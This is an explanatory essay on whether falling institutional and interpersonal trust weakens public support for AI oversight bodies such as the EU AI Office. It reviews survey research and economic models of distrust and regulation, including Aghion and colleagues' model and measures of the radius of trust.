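# Whether declining institutional trust undermines public support for AI oversight bodies

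## What the question asks and the terms it needs

An AI oversight body is a public or publicly mandated organisation that tests, licenses, inspects or sets rules for AI systems and the companies that make them. Most are a few years old, and they range from a European office that can have a company fined to a United Nations panel that writes reports. All of them depend on legislators to grant money and powers, voters to tolerate the costs, and companies to hand over information and follow the rules. Trust in public institutions has fallen in many Western countries, raising the worry that AI oversight will lose the support it needs.

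Opinion polls show that large majorities in many countries want AI regulated, and that many of the same people doubt the governments that would do it. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 2026, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Yet Kenworthy's *Trust* (2025) documents a sharp drop in Americans' trust in their federal government in the 1960s and 1970s, and a slight further decline since. People can evidently want rules while distrusting the rule-maker, so a fall in trust need not lead to opposition to oversight. Working out what it does lead to requires defining some terms.

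### Whom people trust

Researchers commonly classify trust by who or what is trusted. *Three forms of trust and their association* (Newton and Zmerli, 2011) distinguishes trust in particular people, people in general and political institutions.

Particularized trust is trust in people one knows or considers part of one's own group. Giving a neighbour the house keys for a fortnight is an example based on acquaintance. Lending money to a near-stranger because she belongs to the same church is an example based on shared membership. Newton and Zmerli deliberately chose a definition that covers both. In one experiment they cite, Americans tended to trust strangers from their own group, while Japanese participants put more trust in strangers with a link to their personal network, so "local" trust may not mean the same thing in every country.

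Generalized trust is trust in people one does not know, such as a stranger in a café asked to watch a laptop. Surveys usually measure it by asking whether "most people can be trusted" or one can't be too careful. Kenworthy reports that about a third of Americans choose the first answer. More of them agree that most people would try to be fair, so he advises some caution in calling Americans untrusting. Newton and Zmerli report that more than half the population gave the trusting answer in only eight of 93 countries in the World Values Survey of 2000.

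Institutional trust, which many studies call political trust, is trust in public bodies such as parliaments, courts and agencies. American surveys have long asked how often people trust "the government in Washington" to do what is right. Because that question is about government as a whole, the answers may reveal little about trust in a specialised agency that respondents have barely heard of, such as the one that inspects their tap water.

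A person's trust radius is how wide a circle of people they trust, as distinct from how strong that trust is. A farmer who would lend a cousin a month's income but counts the change twice in the next town has strong trust and a short radius. The classic extreme example is a southern Italian town that the political scientist Edward Banfield described in 1958 and called Montegrano. According to Newton and Zmerli's summary, people there trusted their families and automatically distrusted everyone else, including politicians.

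Social capital is a broader term for the networks, norms and trust that let people cooperate. It includes "bonding" ties between similar people, such as those in an extended family that pools its savings, and "bridging" ties between different people, such as those in a choir that draws singers from all over a city. A town can have many bonding ties but few bridging ones.

Newton and Zmerli found three views in the literature on whether strong local trust crowds out wider trust. The first is that all forms of trust rise and fall together, because of personality or because good institutions encourage every kind. The second is that close reliance on kin teaches people to divide the world into "we" and "they", which reduces wider trust. The third is that anyone who trusts people in general must logically also trust some people in particular, but the reverse does not follow. They analysed the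 World Values Survey of 2005–07, to their knowledge the first comparative survey to measure particularized trust alongside generalized trust and trust in political institutions. All three forms were positively associated. Particularized trust appeared to be necessary but not sufficient for generalized trust, and both appeared to be necessary but not sufficient for trust in political institutions.

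Given that result, we can't infer from strong attachment to family and neighbours alone that people are withdrawing from everyone else. But the data come from a single survey wave, so they show which attitudes go together, not how those attitudes respond to a change in the environment. This limitation matters here because people worry that AI will bring such a change.

### Doubt, legitimacy and compliance

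Information disorder is a state in which false, misleading or unverifiable content is common enough to make people doubt what they see. For example, a voter might receive a clip of a candidate taking a bribe and be unable to tell whether it is real, then dismiss a genuine clip the next day. Dismissing the genuine clip is the more worrying reaction here, because she loses true information.

Perceived legitimacy is the belief, among people affected by a body's decisions, that the body has the right to make them. It differs from agreement with the decisions themselves. A footballer may be certain that the referee got the penalty wrong and still accept that the decision was the referee's to make.

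Compliance means that a person or organization follows a body's rules. For example, a restaurant complies with food law by keeping its fridge at the required temperature. The owner may do so because she thinks the rule is sensible, accepts the inspectors' authority, or fears a fine. Only the first two motives have much to do with trust.

### The worry as a chain of four claims

With these terms the argument from AI-made falsehood to failing oversight breaks into four causal claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

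1. AI-made content spreads doubt. If this is right, people who meet such content, or who merely hear how common it is, will become less willing to believe true material than comparable people who did not. Getting better at spotting fakes would not count. Nor would a dip in confidence that is gone within a week.

2. Doubt narrows trust to local groups. Here the same people must go on trusting family and neighbours while their trust in strangers falls. If trust in everybody drops by the same amount, its level has changed and its radius has not. A single survey cannot settle this; it takes repeated measurements or an experiment.

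3. Narrower trust lowers support for distant regulators. People with a short radius must back national and international bodies less than people with a long radius who resemble them in education, income and party, and their support must fall when their radius shrinks. Distance also has to be what drives the effect. If the same people reject the town's own inspectors just as firmly, the explanation lies elsewhere.

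4. Lower support weakens compliance. Where a regulator loses public backing, rule-breaking must rise even though inspections and penalties stay the same. A regulator that loses its budget along with its popularity will also see more violations, but by a different path, and one that legislators can block by protecting the budget.

Effects shrink with each step in a chain like this. Suppose, for illustration, that each step were moderately strong, so that a shift of one standard deviation (a common measure of how widely people or organisations differ) in the cause moved the result by 0.3 standard deviations. In a simple linear model with no other paths, the effect of AI-made content on compliance would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.008 of a standard deviation. No ordinary survey of one or two thousand people could detect that. For the effect to be large, either every link would have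 to be very strong or there would have to be other paths that skip some of the steps.

A run of faked videos of ministers might damage trust in government directly, without changing people's view of strangers. So if the second link fails, this version of the argument fails, but AI-made falsehoods could still harm regulators.

Causation may also run in roughly the reverse direction of the third claim. Kenworthy thinks confidence in government likely affects how far people trust one another. In his data, the two kinds of trust have fallen together in the United States, with a correlation of 0.85 over time, and the correlation across countries is 0.76. The correlation over time is weak evidence for any cause, though, because two series that both decline for decades will correlate strongly whatever the reason. The foreign-born share of the US population has an even stronger correlation with trust,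 at −0.93, yet Kenworthy points out that trust fell fastest in years when that share was low. The American record does show that trust in government fell most steeply around the Vietnam War and Watergate, half a century before people could generate convincing fake videos at home.

### Wanting regulation, trusting a regulator, obeying it

"Support" can refer to three outcomes that don't necessarily change together. People can want AI to be regulated, which is a policy preference. They can trust a particular regulator, which is a judgement about its competence and whose interests it serves. They can also obey it, which is behaviour. A nurse might want the law to require testing of diagnostic AI, suspect the national agency of being too close to the industry, and follow its reporting rules because her hospital insists on it. She supports regulation and distrusts the regulator, but her compliance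 has little to do with either opinion.

People often treat evidence about one outcome as evidence about another. In the same Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% of respondents thought it would be good to slow AI development. This shows support for restraint, but not whom those respondents would trust to impose it.

Most of the people whose trust is falling do not have to obey AI regulators themselves. The rules for the most capable models apply to a few companies with large legal departments, and public opinion affects those companies indirectly, through legislators, customers, employees and courts. Other rules cover many more firms. Since August 2026 the European Union's main AI law, the AI Act, has placed transparency duties on businesses that provide or deploy certain AI systems, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A regulator with that many firms to watch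 has to rely more on their willingness to comply. The fourth claim could easily be true of these firms but false of the companies that develop the most capable models.

### The oversight bodies and their powers in December 2026

The European Commission has the widest formal powers of the bodies at issue. Its web pages say that its AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and underlie chatbots. Those rules took effect a year before anyone could enforce them (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to request documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's access to the European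 market. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission can fine a company just for refusing an information request, wherever the company has its headquarters. American companies are therefore subject to a regulator that American voters did not choose and cannot remove.

It is less certain that the office has enough staff to use these powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain judged the office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

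In the United States, President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 calls for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government early access to "covered frontier models", meaning those with advanced cyber capabilities. A classified benchmarking process identifies which models qualify. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), states that nothing in the order authorises mandatory licensing or pre-clearance. Some officials had earlier likened the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, but the signed text rules that out, as Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes. The government gets up to 30 days with a model before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. A May draft had allowed 90 days, according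 to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The framework was still not public three months later. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (9 September 2026), a group of advocates including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) urged the president to release it. Secrecy makes the question of trust awkward to ask, since people can hardly form a view of a procedure they have not seen.

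The second American arrangement is the White House Accord of 29 September 2026, a set of voluntary commitments. Its signatories agreed to work with independent auditors and to keep their AI tools from breaking into technical systems, The Straits Times reported. On 3 December six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A government task force under the Director of National Intelligence met the companies to settle the timetable. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges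 remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Compliance here means keeping a voluntary promise, and the auditors who check it will be working for the companies that made it.

The UK's AI Security Institute is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The British government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. It tests advanced models with their developers' cooperation and publishes research on the risks. It is not a regulator and cannot fine a company or block a release, so its influence depends on companies continuing to give it access to their models and on ministers acting on its findings.

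The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025, is the body furthest from any voter. Its 40 members assess the evidence on AI's risks, opportunities and effects and report on it without prescribing policy. The panel makes no rules that a company or state could break. Its reports have an effect only where governments and publics believe them, so a loss of trust would affect the panel through the third claim in the chain, not the fourth.

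## Theories of how distrust changes the demand for regulation

Theories disagree about the third claim in the chain, that people with narrow trust give distant regulators less support. One influential economic model implies that distrustful people want more regulation, even when they know that officials take bribes. Political scientists have a theory closer to the intuition that few people would knowingly give power to officials they distrust, but it applies mainly to people who expect to lose something from a policy. The older literature on social capital is mostly about whether people can make shared rules work at all.

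### Trust in government as a shortcut

Few voters read bills, but they can judge a policy by how much they trust the government. This shortcut is called the trust heuristic, and in its basic form it predicts that support for government action falls when trust falls. For example, someone who hears of a plan to license AI developers will struggle to work out whether the licences would prevent any harm, or whether officials would give them to their friends, but she knows roughly what she thinks of the government.

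In *Why Trust Matters*, Hetherington (2006) argues that American public policy had become more conservative since the 1960s, although the public had not, because people lost faith in the government's ability to deliver liberal programmes while still sharing many of their aims. One of his cases is the comprehensive health reform of the mid-1990s. Opponents easily turned the public against it because people who felt they could afford insurance worried that a large new federal bureaucracy would make things worse for them.

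Trust seems to matter when people have something to lose. People who will gain from a programme need little trust to want it, but those who have to pay for it, or accept a policy that offends their principles, need to believe that the sacrifice will achieve something. In *Political Trust, Ideology, and Public Support for Government Spending*, Rudolph and Evans (2005) found that trust had a significantly stronger effect on support for spending among conservatives, who have to compromise their principles more when the government spends, than among liberals. *Political trust, ideology, and public support for tax cuts* (Rudolph, 2009) found the reverse pattern for tax cuts, where trust raised support only among liberals. The political scientist David Macdonald found that Americans who trust their government are also more willing to spend on foreign aid, which taxpayers fund and whose most visible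 benefits go abroad.

The tax-cut result shows that the trust heuristic applies to cutting government as well as expanding it. Trust makes people more willing to accept either when it goes against their interests or beliefs. If a government proposes to license AI developers, distrust should reduce support among free-market conservatives and people who like their chatbot as it is. If it proposes to scrap existing AI rules, distrust should reduce support among people who fear the technology. The same fall in trust could therefore make it harder both to create an AI regulator and to abolish an existing one.

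The heuristic may also work only for issues that people have in mind when they think about the government. *Political trust and redistribution preferences* (Devine, 2024) describes American research which found that, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, trust in government was related to people's views on foreign and defence policy but not to their views on race policy or redistribution. By that logic, trust should start to affect people's views on AI oversight once they see AI as something the government is handling well or badly.

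Most of the evidence for the heuristic comes from surveys that compare trusting and distrustful people at one point in time. The heuristic has held up poorly in experiments that change people's trust. *Does Trust in Government Increase Support for Redistribution?* (Peyton, 2020) reports three survey experiments that produced large increases in political trust. Support for redistribution barely changed, and the effects were no larger than in two placebo experiments.

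Devine then tested the theory under conditions meant to favour it, in four experiments with nearly 7,000 people in the UK. Participants read a short text in which an anonymous scientist who had worked with the government described it as either competent and honest or incompetent and dishonest, or they read a placebo text about working in a bookshop. The texts about government shifted trust by, on average, about a third of the gap between Labour and Conservative voters, but did not detectably change how much people wanted the state to spend on pensions, the health service or the unemployed. In two of the experiments, half the respondents learned that more spending would mean higher taxes, which is where the heuristic should have the most force, but the texts had no detectable effect on their spending preferences either.

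An effect might take years to appear, so Devine also used a Swiss survey that followed about 12,600 people over 19 years. When a person's trust changed, their views on social spending did not change with it, even after a lag. The most trusting people favoured social spending slightly more than the least trusting, by about 0.1 on a three-point scale. This suggests that trust and policy views both reflect some stable feature of a person, such as upbringing or temperament. One Swiss result fits the cost condition: trust was associated with more support for redistribution among right-wing respondents and less among left-wing ones. But the association did not differ in this way by income, and Devine finds it hard to conclude anything from the left-right difference.

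All these experiments were about redistribution, on which many people have held opinions for decades. Opinions about licensing AI models are newer and probably less firmly held, so a change in trust could affect them more.

### A model in which distrust creates regulation

In *Regulation and Distrust*, Aghion, Algan and colleagues (2010) treat regulation as something people want because they need protection from each other. Their model is simple enough to work through by hand.

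In the model, families choose whether to raise their children to be civic or uncivic. The share of civic people is α. An adult can do routine work, which has a value of zero, or open a business. A business's output, y, is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, so it averages 1/2. A civic owner produces a tiny additional amount, ε. An uncivic owner does harm e to everyone else, for instance by polluting or selling dangerous goods. By assumption, e is greater than 1, so even the most productive uncivic business does more harm than its output is worth.

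People then vote on whether to regulate. Without regulation everyone opens a business, and the average payoff is

A = 1/2 + αε − (1 − α)e

The first two terms are what businesses produce, and the last is the harm from the uncivic share, 1 − α.

Under regulation, nobody can open a business without an official's permission. Officials are drawn from the general population, so a share 1 − α of them are uncivic. Officials can't tell which applicants are civic, so a civic official refuses everyone, while an uncivic official approves anyone who pays a bribe. The only applicants who pay are uncivic ones whose business would earn more than the bribe. A higher bribe brings in more from each payer but deters more applicants, and an uncivic official collects the most by charging 1/2.

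So a business opens only when an uncivic applicant meets an uncivic official, which has a probability of (1 − α)², and when the business would produce more than 1/2, which is true half the time. Such businesses produce 3/4 on average. The bribes themselves cancel out, because they only move money from one person to another. The average payoff with regulation is therefore

R = ((1 − α)²/2)(3/4 − e)

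Because e is greater than 1, R is never above zero. Regulation here can only limit the damage, and whether that is worth having depends on how many people are civic. With e = 2 and ε close to zero, the payoffs are:

| Share of civic people (α) | Without regulation (A) | With regulation (R) | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.5 | −0.625 | Regulate |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.16 | Regulate |
| 0.73 | −0.05 | −0.05 | Tie |
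| 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.006 | Don't regulate |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | Don't regulate |

When α = 0, every official is corrupt, yet people still vote to regulate because, as Aghion and colleagues write, "Government is bad, but business is worse." Without regulation, everyone opens a business, which yields 0.5 in output and 2 in harm. With regulation, officials demand bribes that keep out the less productive half, so harm falls to 1 while output falls only to 0.375. The corrupt licensing office works like a crude tax on harmful businesses. People would do better still with a complete ban, which gives a payoff of zero, so they want even more control than they have.

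So far α, the share of people who are civic, has been fixed. But families choose whether to raise civic children based on the society they expect. If they expect no regulation, a civic child will earn slightly more than an uncivic one because of ε, and both will suffer the same harm from others. If they expect regulation, a civic child will never be able to open a business, while an uncivic child can pay bribes to open one and take bribes when she serves as an official. The uncivic child's advantage is then 3/8 of (1 − α), or about 0.19 when half of all people are civic.

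The model therefore has two equilibria, or self-sustaining states. Above the threshold of about 0.73, nobody votes for regulation, people do better by being civic, and society moves towards α = 1. Below it, people vote for regulation, they do better by being corrupt, and society moves towards α = 0. The pull towards the good equilibrium looks weak because it depends on a bonus that the economists added mainly to break ties. But they report that a version in which civic people gain by cooperating with each other also has two stable equilibria.

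With these numbers, a fall in α from 0.95 to 0.85 changes nobody's vote, but a fall from 0.78 to 0.68 crosses the threshold and moves the whole society from free entry to regulation. If real countries worked like this, small changes in trust would usually have no effect on the demand for regulation and would occasionally have a very large one.

### How well the model fits the data

Aghion and colleagues compared up to 57 countries. They measured distrust by the share of people who say one can't be too careful with others, and regulation by the number of steps needed to open a business legally. Distrust explains about a third of the variation between countries in those steps. After adjusting for income, education and population, a country with ten percentage points more distrust has roughly 15% more steps. Distrust is more weakly linked to rigid employment law, explaining 11% of the variation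 on its own.

A correlation between distrust and existing rules doesn't show that distrustful people asked for them, so the economists also looked at individuals. Among more than 73,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, people who distrusted others were more likely than trusting people in the same country to think that the government should take more responsibility and that competition is harmful. These differences were statistically significant but small, at 0.16 and 0.10 points on ten-point scales. Distrust of major companies was much more strongly linked to hostility to competition, at 0.39 points.

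The model's most surprising prediction is that people who distrust officials will still want more government. In the World Values Survey, people with no confidence in civil servants were about as likely as others to want the government to take more responsibility. This fits the model better than it fits the trust heuristic, which predicts they would want less. In a 2006 survey of 28 post-communist countries, people who distrusted the government were about three percentage points more likely to say that a planned economy may sometimes be preferable to a market one. But some of them may have distrusted their current government because it had dismantled the planned economy. The analysis adjusts for whether respondents felt better off than before 1989, which only partly addresses this problem.

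The evidence is weakest on causation. Most of the data compare countries or people at one time, and Aghion and colleagues describe their findings on the demand for regulation as consistent with an effect of distrust, "if not proving" it. The correlation between distrust and regulation also does not hold among poor countries. Several of the exceptions are former communist states with high distrust and light regulation. Aghion and colleagues explain that these countries had not yet reached an equilibrium. They may well be right, but treating exceptions as temporary makes their model harder to refute.

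The same former communist states offer the closest thing to a test of whether regulation affects trust. The model predicts that when a low-trust society suddenly removes state controls, corruption rises, people want the controls back and trust falls further. In the 2006 survey, 81% of households in these countries thought corruption had increased since 1989. Between 1990 and 2000, distrust of civil servants rose by about 12 percentage points more there than in the OECD's mostly rich member countries. Distrust of other people rose by only 2.5 points more, a difference that could be due to chance. Much else changed in those years, including a collapse in output, so it's hard to attribute any of these shifts to deregulation.

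### Distrust of whom?

The model in *Regulation and Distrust* draws business owners and officials from the same population, so anyone who distrusts one group has reason to distrust the other, but real people distinguish between them. Pitlik and Kouba (2014), in *Does social distrust always lead to a stronger support for government intervention?*, studied more than 100,000 people in 37 OECD and EU countries and found that generalized trust on its own had almost no relationship with wanting government intervention. Among equally distrustful people, those with more confidence in the state than in major companies wanted more intervention than those with more confidence in companies. Pitlik and Kouba conclude that distrustful people don't always want more regulation, and note that *Regulation and Distrust* had tested its claim about corrupt governments only indirectly.

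When the two kinds of confidence were separated, confidence in companies had the stronger association with support for intervention. A one standard deviation rise in confidence in companies was associated with a fall of 0.12 standard deviations in support, while the same rise in confidence in the state was associated with an increase of only 0.02.

Czeglédi (2022), in *Why does the confidence in companies ... affect the demand for regulation differently across countries?*, found the same lopsided pattern on a larger scale. He ran the same analysis for each of 289 available combinations of country and survey wave, covering 113 countries. Confidence in companies significantly lowered the demand for regulation in 125 cases. Confidence in government had a significant effect in 123 cases, but it raised demand in 57 and lowered it in 66, so the average was close to zero. Even the effect of confidence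 in companies was modest. A difference of one standard deviation mattered about as much as the difference between having only secondary education and having some higher education.

Czeglédi argues that people who distrust government still want regulation because, when they consider regulating a market, they think about the failings of companies and forget that governments fail too. In *Regulation and Distrust*, by contrast, they have compared corrupt officials with dishonest businesses and prefer the officials. These explanations are hard to distinguish using the surveys, but they have different implications for AI. If people haven't thought about regulators' failings, a campaign that draws attention to them could reduce support for regulation. It would have less effect on people who have already taken those failings into account.

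*Radical Distrust* (Pitlik and Rode, 2019) found that, across 68 democracies, people who trust others hold more moderate views on government intervention. Distrust might therefore push some people towards heavy state control and others towards almost none, leaving average support for intervention unchanged.

### Applying the model to AI companies

*Regulation and Distrust* is about how hard it is to open an ordinary business, so applying it to AI companies is an inference, though in one respect it seems a natural one. The Americans who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm were expressing distrust of companies, the attitude most consistently linked to wanting regulation.

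Other parts of the model apply less well to AI. In the model, officials are as honest as the businesses they license, but the European officials who oversee American AI companies come from a different society. The model's only form of regulation is to forbid entry, while most AI rules now in force require companies to test AI models, disclose information or label content. Assuming that e is greater than 1 also means that every careless AI company would do more harm than good, however useful its products. People who expect an AI catastrophe may believe that, but someone who mainly worries about bad homework help probably doesn't. With a smaller e, the case for regulating regardless of the drawbacks is much weaker.

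### Narrow trust and distant bodies

Neither theory so far covers distance in much detail. Both treat an agency in Brussels and an inspector in the town hall as "the government". The idea that distance matters comes from social capital theory, which holds that people who trust only people in their own village will have trouble dealing with anyone further away.

People in Montegrano, a southern Italian town, trusted only their families. Edward Banfield explained their behaviour by a rule he called amoral familism, under which people pursue immediate gains for their own household and assume that everyone else is doing the same. People who live by this rule won't organise for a common purpose because they expect others to leave the work to them. They obey the law only when they fear punishment. They also assume that anyone who claims to act for the public good is a fraud, which makes an honest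 regulator's job harder.

Robert Putnam extended the argument from one town to a whole country. Italy set up most of its regional governments in 1970 with similar powers, and Putnam found that they worked far better in regions with many choirs, sports clubs and other voluntary associations. He thought such groups teach people to cooperate with those outside the family and to expect cooperation in return. Citizens with that habit can also work together to monitor officials. Francis Fukuyama similarly argued that where people trust only relatives, they find it hard to build large private companies run by professional managers.

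A distant regulator depends on trust between strangers, which these writers thought was missing. A company that reports a dangerous fault in its own AI model has to trust officials it has never met not to leak the report, and rivals it has never met to report their own faults. International rules also depend on each state believing that the others are enforcing them. Someone who expects strangers to cheat will think such a system puts honest participants at a disadvantage.

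People with narrow trust may still want regulation. Banfield thought that the weak in a society like Montegrano would favour a regime that kept order with a strong hand. Fukuyama argued that people who don't trust each other need formal rules, and often courts and force, to cooperate at all. On this point social capital theory is closer to *Regulation and Distrust* than to the trust heuristic. When Aghion and colleagues summarise the paper's model, they describe becoming civic as investing in social capital. Narrow trust should make rules work less well, but people can think rules are necessary even if they also think them unworkable.

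Trust may also increase support for government where a policy depends on everyone contributing. Pitlik and Kouba describe work by Andreas Bergh, Christian Bjørnskov and Gert Svendsen, who argue that trusting societies can sustain large welfare states because fewer people cheat on benefits or taxes and the bureaucracy is easier to control. The Nordic countries show both patterns. They have high trust and make it easy to open a business, yet in the data of Aghion and colleagues, Finland, Norway and Sweden have stricter employment laws than would be expected from their trust levels. A licence that keeps careless AI developers out of the market is more like entry regulation, which distrust increases demand for, while a jointly funded international inspectorate is more like a welfare state because it works only if most members pay and do not cheat.

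Newton and Zmerli's finding that the various forms of trust tend to occur together also complicates the argument from narrow trust. Montegrano may not be typical of societies that lose trust.

### From fair institutions to trust

In Putnam's account, people who trust each other get better government institutions. The political scientists Bo Rothstein and Dietlind Stolle argue the reverse, that people learn whether strangers are trustworthy partly from the police, courts and public offices they deal with. An office that treats everyone by the same rules gives people reasons to trust each other more. But if a woman has to bribe a clerk to get a building permit, she has reason to trust people less, because she learns that the clerk is dishonest, infers that her neighbours with new extensions probably paid too, and sees that she has become someone who bribes.

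Rothstein and Stolle emphasize impartial treatment by the institutions that apply the law, and much less so parliaments and parties, which are supposed to take sides. This distinction could help an AI oversight body. Voters who despise the governing party might still accept an agency that visibly applies the same tests to every company. But very few people will deal with an AI regulator in person, so most would judge it from news reports, which would influence them less than being asked for a bribe by a clerk.

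The argument also fits the model of Aghion and colleagues, where regulation breeds distrust only because some officials are corrupt. People raised to be uncivic gain an advantage under regulation only by paying and taking bribes. If every official were honest, that advantage would disappear, and regulation would no longer reward the uncivic behaviour that made people want it.

If fair institutions create trust, correlations between trust and regulation are harder to interpret. A country with honest officials could have trusting citizens and light regulation even if trust had no effect on what people want from the government. Only studies that follow people over time, or change their trust experimentally, can separate these explanations, and the best so far are about welfare spending.

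### What each theory predicts for AI oversight

None of these theorists was writing about AI, so the predictions in the table are extrapolations. The theories disagree mainly about whether distrustful people want AI regulated. Strong demand for rules among people who distrust the government would count against a simple version of the trust heuristic.

| Theory | Wanting AI regulated | Trusting a particular regulator | Obeying its rules |
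|---|---|---|---|
| Trust heuristic | Distrust of government lowers demand, mainly among people who expect the rules to cost them money or offend their principles | Distrust spreads to the regulator if people judge it by the government behind it | Distrust lowers compliance where obeying is costly |
| *Regulation and Distrust* | Distrust of other people and of companies raises demand, even if officials are corrupt | Distrust extends to officials, who are no more honest than anyone else | Uncivic companies bribe their way past the rules |
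| Social capital theory | Unclear: people may want strict rules because they can't rely on each other | Narrow trust lowers confidence, most of all in distant bodies | Compliance falls when people expect others to cheat |
| Fair institutions create trust | No clear prediction | Confidence depends on whether the regulator treats everyone alike | Impartial enforcement raises compliance, because people expect others to obey too |

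## Survey evidence on how far trust reaches and whether it is narrowing

Social capital theory predicts that distant regulators will struggle where people trust only a small circle. To test this, researchers need to measure how far trust reaches. The usual survey question, whether "most people can be trusted", doesn't measure this because each respondent decides who "most people" are.

A retired postman in a Welsh valley and a flight attendant in Singapore might both say that most people can be trusted, though he is thinking of the few hundred households on his old round and she is thinking of passengers from forty countries. Researchers call this the radius problem. It also distorts comparisons between countries, because one country may score highly because its people trust strangers, and another because its people take the question to be about colleagues and cousins.

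Researchers can address this problem by asking respondents whom they had in mind. In the survey behind *Assessing the validity of generalized trust questions*, half the respondents answered a question about "most people" and half answered one about "people in your local area". All of them then described in their own words who had come to mind. Landesvatter and Bauer (2024), in *How Valid Are Trust Survey Measures?*, also used open-ended follow-up questions, and they describe a growing debate about whether trust questions measure the same thing in everyone. But someone has to classify all those answers, so comparing dozens of countries requires a method that takes less work.

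### Estimating the radius

The 2005–07 round of the World Values Survey measured how much people trusted six groups, on a four-point scale from "completely" to "not at all". Three were groups close to the respondent, which researchers call in-groups: family, neighbourhood and people the respondent knows personally. The more distant out-groups were people met for the first time, people of another religion and people of another nationality.

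Delhey, Newton and Welzel's *How General Is Trust in “Most People”?* (2011) used these questions to work out what "most people" means in each of 51 countries. It compared two groups within each country, those who say that most people can be trusted and those who say the opposite. If the trusting group has much more faith in foreigners and new acquaintances, then "most people" in that country must include them. If the groups differ mainly in how much they trust relatives and neighbours, the phrase refers to a small circle.

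Here is a simplified version of the calculation for two invented countries. In both, 40% of people say that most people can be trusted. The trust scores run from 1 (not at all) to 4 (completely).

| Invented figures | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Say "most people can be trusted" | 40% | 40% |
| In-group trust, those who say yes | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| In-group trust, those who say no | 3.4 | 3.1 |
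| Gap in in-group trust | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Out-group trust, those who say yes | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| Out-group trust, those who say no | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Gap in out-group trust | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Out-group share of the two gaps (radius) | 0.89 | 0.14 |
| Level × radius | 36 | 6 |

The standard question would rank the two countries equally. In Country A, though, a yes answer indicates a good deal about how someone feels about foreigners and almost nothing about how they feel about their family. The reverse is true in Country B. Multiplying the level of trust by its radius gives Country A a combined score six times as high as Country B's.

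A radius calculated this way measures what "most people" means in a country, which isn't quite the same as how many outsiders people there trust. Suppose everyone in Country B gave out-groups a score of 3.0, whatever they thought of "most people". The gap in out-group trust would be zero, and so would the radius, even though people in Country B would now trust outsiders more than people in Country A do. The direct answers about each group are therefore better evidence than the radius score for judging whether people are withdrawing into local circles.

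### Where the circle is wide

Delhey and colleagues found that "most people" refers mainly to out-groups in 41 of the 51 countries, so the standard question is a reasonable measure of trust in strangers in most places. The radius of trust was substantially narrower in countries with a Confucian tradition and wider in rich countries. Adjusting for the radius changed some countries' rankings greatly.

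Adjusting for the radius of trust lowers a country's score most when the score is high and the radius is narrow, and China is the obvious candidate. In the World Values Survey round of 2017–22, 64% of Chinese respondents said that most people can be trusted, according to the Policy Institute at King's College London's *UK public among most trusting in world*. China ranked second of 24 countries, behind Norway (72%) and just ahead of Sweden (63%). If many Chinese respondents were thinking of people they know, the similar scores for China and Sweden result from the question's wording and don't show that people in the two countries are about equally ready to trust a stranger.

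Reeskens (2013), in *But who are those "most people" that can be trusted?*, measured the radius of trust differently, comparing answers to the standard question with tolerance of various groups in 29 European societies, using the 2008 European Values Study. People who trusted others were more accepting of cultural minorities and of people whose behaviour others consider deviant, but they were hardly more tolerant of political extremists than distrustful people were, so even broad trust evidently has limits. Tolerance is a weaker attitude than trust, however, since people may not object to a group living next door and still not trust its members.

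Reeskens also found that economic modernization, more than anything else, determined how wide the radius was, which agrees with the finding about rich countries. van Hoorn (2015), in *Individualist–Collectivist Culture and Trust Radius*, offers a cultural explanation. Across 36 countries and up to 44,845 people, the trust radius was wider in individualist cultures than in collectivist ones. The association was strong enough for him to suggest that a wide radius may be inherent to individualism. This makes some sense, since people who don't depend on relatives for jobs, loans and marriage prospects have to deal with strangers all the time.

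Wealth, individualism and the absence of a Confucian tradition tend to occur in the same countries, so data from a few dozen countries can't show which of them widens trust. All three change slowly, so if they were the only influences, a few years of fake videos would be unlikely to shorten a society's trust radius much.

### Whether close trust crowds out wider trust

Newton and Zmerli also used the six group questions and found that people who trust those close to them tend to trust others more. They averaged the answers for the three close groups and for the three distant ones, using data from more than 29,000 people in 22 democracies. In every country, people trusted the close groups more than the distant ones. The averages were 3.3 out of 4 for close groups and 2.3 for distant ones.

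The correlation between close and distant trust was positive in all 22 countries, ranging from 0.24 in India to 0.54 in the United States, and was 0.49 in the pooled data.

People who distrust close groups, such as neighbours, rarely trust distant ones, such as foreigners. Only 0.6% of respondents trusted distant groups without trusting close ones. Since about 8% had low trust in close groups, at most about one in thirteen of those people had high trust in distant groups, compared with 45% of people with high trust in close groups. Of the people with high trust in distant groups, 99% also had high trust in close groups, but this figure is less informative because 92% of all respondents did.

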